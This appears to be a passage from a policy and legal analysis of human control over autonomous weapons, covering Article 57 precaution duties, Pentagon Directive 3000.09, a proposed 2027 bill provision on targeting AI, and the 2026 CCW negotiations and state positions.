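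Commanders must do only what is "feasible" to verify a target. The 1980 UN protocol on mines and booby traps defines feasible precautions as those that are "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances, and many states read Article 57 similarly. An officer who has a day to decide must therefore check more than an officer who has a minute. In the Minab school strike, the duty to verify mattered more than the duty to suspend, because the second missile hit less than a minute after the first, leaving little time to suspend the attack.

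The duty to suspend works only if new information reaches a person in time, that person has the authority to act on it, and the weapon still responds to commands. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the duty extends only to people with the "authority and practical possibility" to stop the attack. This limit is fair to a gunner whose shell is already in the air. It also means that designers can affect who has the duty, because nobody has the practical possibility of stopping a weapon built without a way to recall it.

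The protocol binds more than 170 states, including Russia, China, Ukraine, Britain, France and Australia. It doesn't bind the United States, Israel or Iran, the main combatants in Operation Epic Fury. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) concluded in a 2005 study that customary law, which binds states without a treaty, contains a similar duty to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend such an attack. The United States objected to the study's methods, but its law-of-war manual also requires feasible precautions.

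### Whether someone has to keep watching

It is disputed whether the duty to suspend an attack requires anyone to monitor it continuously. On a narrow reading, the duty begins only when a problem "becomes apparent", and the clause doesn't require the attacker to look for one. Armies have long fired shells and missiles that they couldn't watch or recall, and the law doesn't forbid these weapons on that ground.

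A broader reading relies on the rest of Article 57, which requires "constant care" to spare civilians throughout military operations. On this reading, commanders have to watch whenever feasible, because if they had to act only on what they happened to see, they could avoid the duty by switching off the video.

The two readings give similar answers for a shell that flies for 40 seconds, but not for forty aircraft that search for six hours. For the aircraft, the commander's duties depend largely on what counts as the attack. If the whole search is one attack, the duty to suspend it lasts six hours, and a commander with a working link and spare officers would struggle to argue that nobody could have watched. If each strike is a separate attack, someone must do everything feasible to verify each target, and a decision made before takeoff is weak verification of a lorry that appears in the fifth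 hour. Either way, the law seems to require more attention the longer a weapon searches, though it doesn't require constant monitoring of every weapon.

It is also unclear to whom the problem must be apparent before the duty begins. When the forty aircraft attacked the convoy of crane lorries, they hit 14 more lorries after the first images of a wreck arrived, nine of them before the officer understood the mistake. If the duty began when the officer understood, it covered only the last five. If it began when the images arrived, it covered all 14, but nobody could have complied at once. Software may detect a problem before any person does, but the duties in the treaty fall on people and states. It is sensible to make the software hold fire or alert an officer as soon as it detects a possible problem, so that it matters less to whom the problem must be apparent.

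### Directive 3000.09

American policy is more specific about equipment. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define "appropriate".

The directive requires the interface to be readily understandable to trained operators, for example by clearly showing which actions they have to take and which the system will take. The interface must also give transparent feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The first requirement addresses the mistake behind the second Patriot shootdown in 2003, when an officer brought the launchers to ready without anticipating that they would fire by themselves.

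The requirement for feedback on status is narrow. A screen could correctly show an aircraft's mode, fuel and radio link while the aircraft attacked a clinic that opened that morning. The directive also calls for data sources that the relevant personnel can audit and explain, and it says the interface should support informed decisions about targets. But it doesn't list what an operator must know about the target or its surroundings.

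Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The forty aircraft would need approval at both stages because an operator who orders strikes on "launchers" has named a type of target, which the directive doesn't count as selecting a specific group of targets. If the aircraft could attack only after a person had selected each target, they would count as semi-autonomous and wouldn't need the senior review. A ship's gun that defends its crew against missiles doesn't need it either, as long as it fires only at objects rather than people and operators can supervise it. The interface and testing requirements still apply to these weapons. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need, but the waiver clause doesn't mention the interface requirements.

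The directive defines an operator-supervised weapon as one that lets people stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Not every autonomous weapon has to meet that definition. However, the department's ethical principles, which the directive applies to AI in weapons, require the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour, though they don't specify how quickly.

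This text may be out of date. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The update was due by 3 September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon issued it. In July, Tan (2026) was still arguing about how to revise the definitions in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, and there was still no agreement on them.

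### Software that only recommends

Directive 3000.09 applies to autonomous systems only if they are weapon systems. It covers targeting functions inside a weapon, such as finding possible targets and pointing them out to an operator. Maven can do similar work at a headquarters, but it falls largely outside the directive because it isn't a weapon. A missile fired at a building Maven recommended would still have to meet the directive's requirements. The directive also excludes unarmed vehicles, so it wouldn't cover the forty aircraft if they only searched and a ship fired the missiles.

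The law of armed conflict still applies to a strike whatever software proposed it, and the department's ethical principles also cover its other AI. But the directive doesn't require any senior official to verify that officers can understand the software's recommendations before a command starts using it.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would have the Pentagon extend the directive to AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about force. That includes AI for planning operations, developing targets and choosing weapons for them.

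Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the magazine that this would be a "big change". He argued that a staff of planners with different expertise has built-in checks, whereas it is almost impossible to understand how AI reached a decision. Retired Lt. Gen. Bill Bender supported oversight but said the challenge would be to loosen the restrictions soon enough as the AI improved.

When the provision was reported in early summer, it was only part of the committee's text, and both chambers and the president still had to approve a final bill. It is unclear whether the provision has survived. Even if it has, copying the weapon rules won't be enough, because switching off a program that recommends targets doesn't remove the targets it has already put on a strike list. New guidelines would have to let an officer trace a bad record to every strike based on it and suspend them all.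 The reported wording leaves such details to the Pentagon.

### What the experts agreed in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Each of its protocols restricts one category of weapon, such as blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026, the convention's group of government experts agreed on a set of elements for a future instrument, as Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) confirmed. The elements are not binding.

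The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised them a week later, in a meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. They describe what an autonomous weapon is and require control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law. They also include measures to reduce risk, based on a requirement that the weapon's use and expected effects "can be understood". Italy's delegate added that people may exercise judgement and control "directly or indirectly". "Indirectly" seems to allow a commander to set limits in advance without watching each strike.

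Earlier drafts were stricter. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged the group to keep two measures from the chair's draft: an assurance that only a human can change a weapon's targets and mission parameters, and "the ability to deactivate or neutralize" the weapon. After the agreement, France listed elements missing from it, including limits on a system changing its own mission parameters. Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on applying human judgement and control. The chair's summary mentions neither monitoring nor deactivation.

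According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair said the day before the agreement that it was difficult to ensure that people understand a system, so the new draft would ensure only that the system can be understood. That standard is reasonable for a designer, who can't control who reads the manual. But the change in wording matters because a system can meet the new standard while the officer on watch does not understand what it is doing.

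The same draft kept some terms that certain delegations didn't accept as part of existing law, and explained what they meant. By the final night, the text no longer mentioned predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) attributes the weakening of the text to certain states, including Russia and the United States. The text also lost its references to design and development, although much of a commander's ability to understand and stop a weapon depends on choices made at that stage.

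Like Directive 3000.09, the elements don't cover software that recommends a target to a person, even if the person approves the target in 20 seconds. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the same expert group, describes weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention, which excludes such software.

### The November conference

In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed turning the elements into a binding protocol. Løvold (2026) reports in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that the seven countries wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft by the end of that year.

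The CCW's Review Conference rejected that timetable on 21 November. According to Jurist, the experts will instead spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether it will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, defended the compromise as a "significant step forward".

The CCW works by consensus, so a majority can't force a decision. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, 70 of them parties to the convention. In November, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots used a looser test and counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. Løvold had expected the United States and Russia to push for voluntary measures, a veto and no firm deadline. They kept the veto and the possibility of a voluntary text, but the experts' mandate has an end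 date.

### Why states disagree

The United States argues that existing law already requires human judgement when attackers distinguish civilians from fighters, weigh the harm and take precautions. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that the United States also argues that a fixed standard could put forces at a disadvantage against enemies who ignore it, and that people remain responsible however much the machine does. In March, the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. At the November conference, it favoured voluntary norms.

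No single time limit can suit every weapon, because a ship's gun may have two seconds to fire while aircraft hunting parked launchers may have several minutes. That doesn't rule out a separate standard for each weapon. The Lieber Institute article broadly favors American flexibility, but warns that without minimum review procedures and stricter control of high-risk functions, the American standard could become more of a formality than a real constraint.

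Russia told the September meeting that it sees no convincing argument for new restrictions, because existing law fully applies and autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. It accepts that human control is important but wants each state to choose what form that control takes. That would let a state declare almost any arrangement sufficient, including one in which a person only switches the weapon on.

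States that want a treaty doubt that existing law is clear enough. Austria warned the same meeting that a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine the law. Al-Monitor (2026) reports a related argument that new rules are needed to close gaps in accountability, because the law places obligations on states and individuals, not on machines. A treaty wouldn't remove differences of interpretation, but it could give states a common text to interpret.

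The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants specific prohibitions added to existing law. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which they wouldn't risk hitting civilians, the wounded or soldiers who are surrendering. The paper would limit other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. This would exclude a civilian bus that carries troops for a while, since it could return to civilian use before the strike.

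The proposed limit would reduce what a commander needs to know, because a missile launcher stays military while a warehouse's status can change from one hour to the next. The forty aircraft could still attack launchers on their own, but not the warehouse where the enemy hid the missiles. The limit wouldn't protect the thirty bus passengers sheltering beside a launcher, since the launcher is still military. Someone would still have to notice them, or the software would need a rule for detecting them.

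In a brief statement in September, China welcomed the report, supported the continued development of rules within the convention and called for a mandate that everyone could accept. The statement didn't address whether the rules should be binding.

### No measurable standard

The table compares what each text requires a person to know, what the person can stop, and whether the text gives a number for either.

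| Text | What someone must know | Power to stop | Measurable standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I, Article 57 | Whether the target is lawful, as far as it is feasible to verify | Cancel or suspend once a problem is apparent | None; it depends on what is feasible |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | The system's status and which actions it will take | Procedures to switch functions off | None; supervised weapons must allow a stop before "unacceptable" damage |
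| House committee's 2027 bill, as reported | Left to Pentagon guidelines | Left to Pentagon guidelines | None |
| CCW elements, as the chair summarised them | Use and expected effects that "can be understood" | Control and human judgement | None |

Allied policies have the same gap. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, compares the American wording with Britain's "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care". It describes an Australian commander who has 90 seconds to authorise a strike recommended by a partner's AI. The legal adviser has 30 seconds, and published Australian doctrine contains no standard for deciding whether that is enough. The article suggests a script of five questions for the adviser, including whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI, which would allow an average of six seconds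 for each question and answer if all five had to fit into the 30 seconds.

An officer could meet a minimum review time, the simplest fix, just by waiting. A better rule would require each programme to state the length of its intervention window and show in tests what share of planted errors trained officers stop within it. The ship's gun and the forty aircraft could then have different figures, which would answer the American objection. The Pentagon's test manual for AI-enabled systems already includes the question of whether users can react in time to prevent harm, but it sets no pass mark. States would still have to agree on how many missed errors are too many, and some would keep their results secret.
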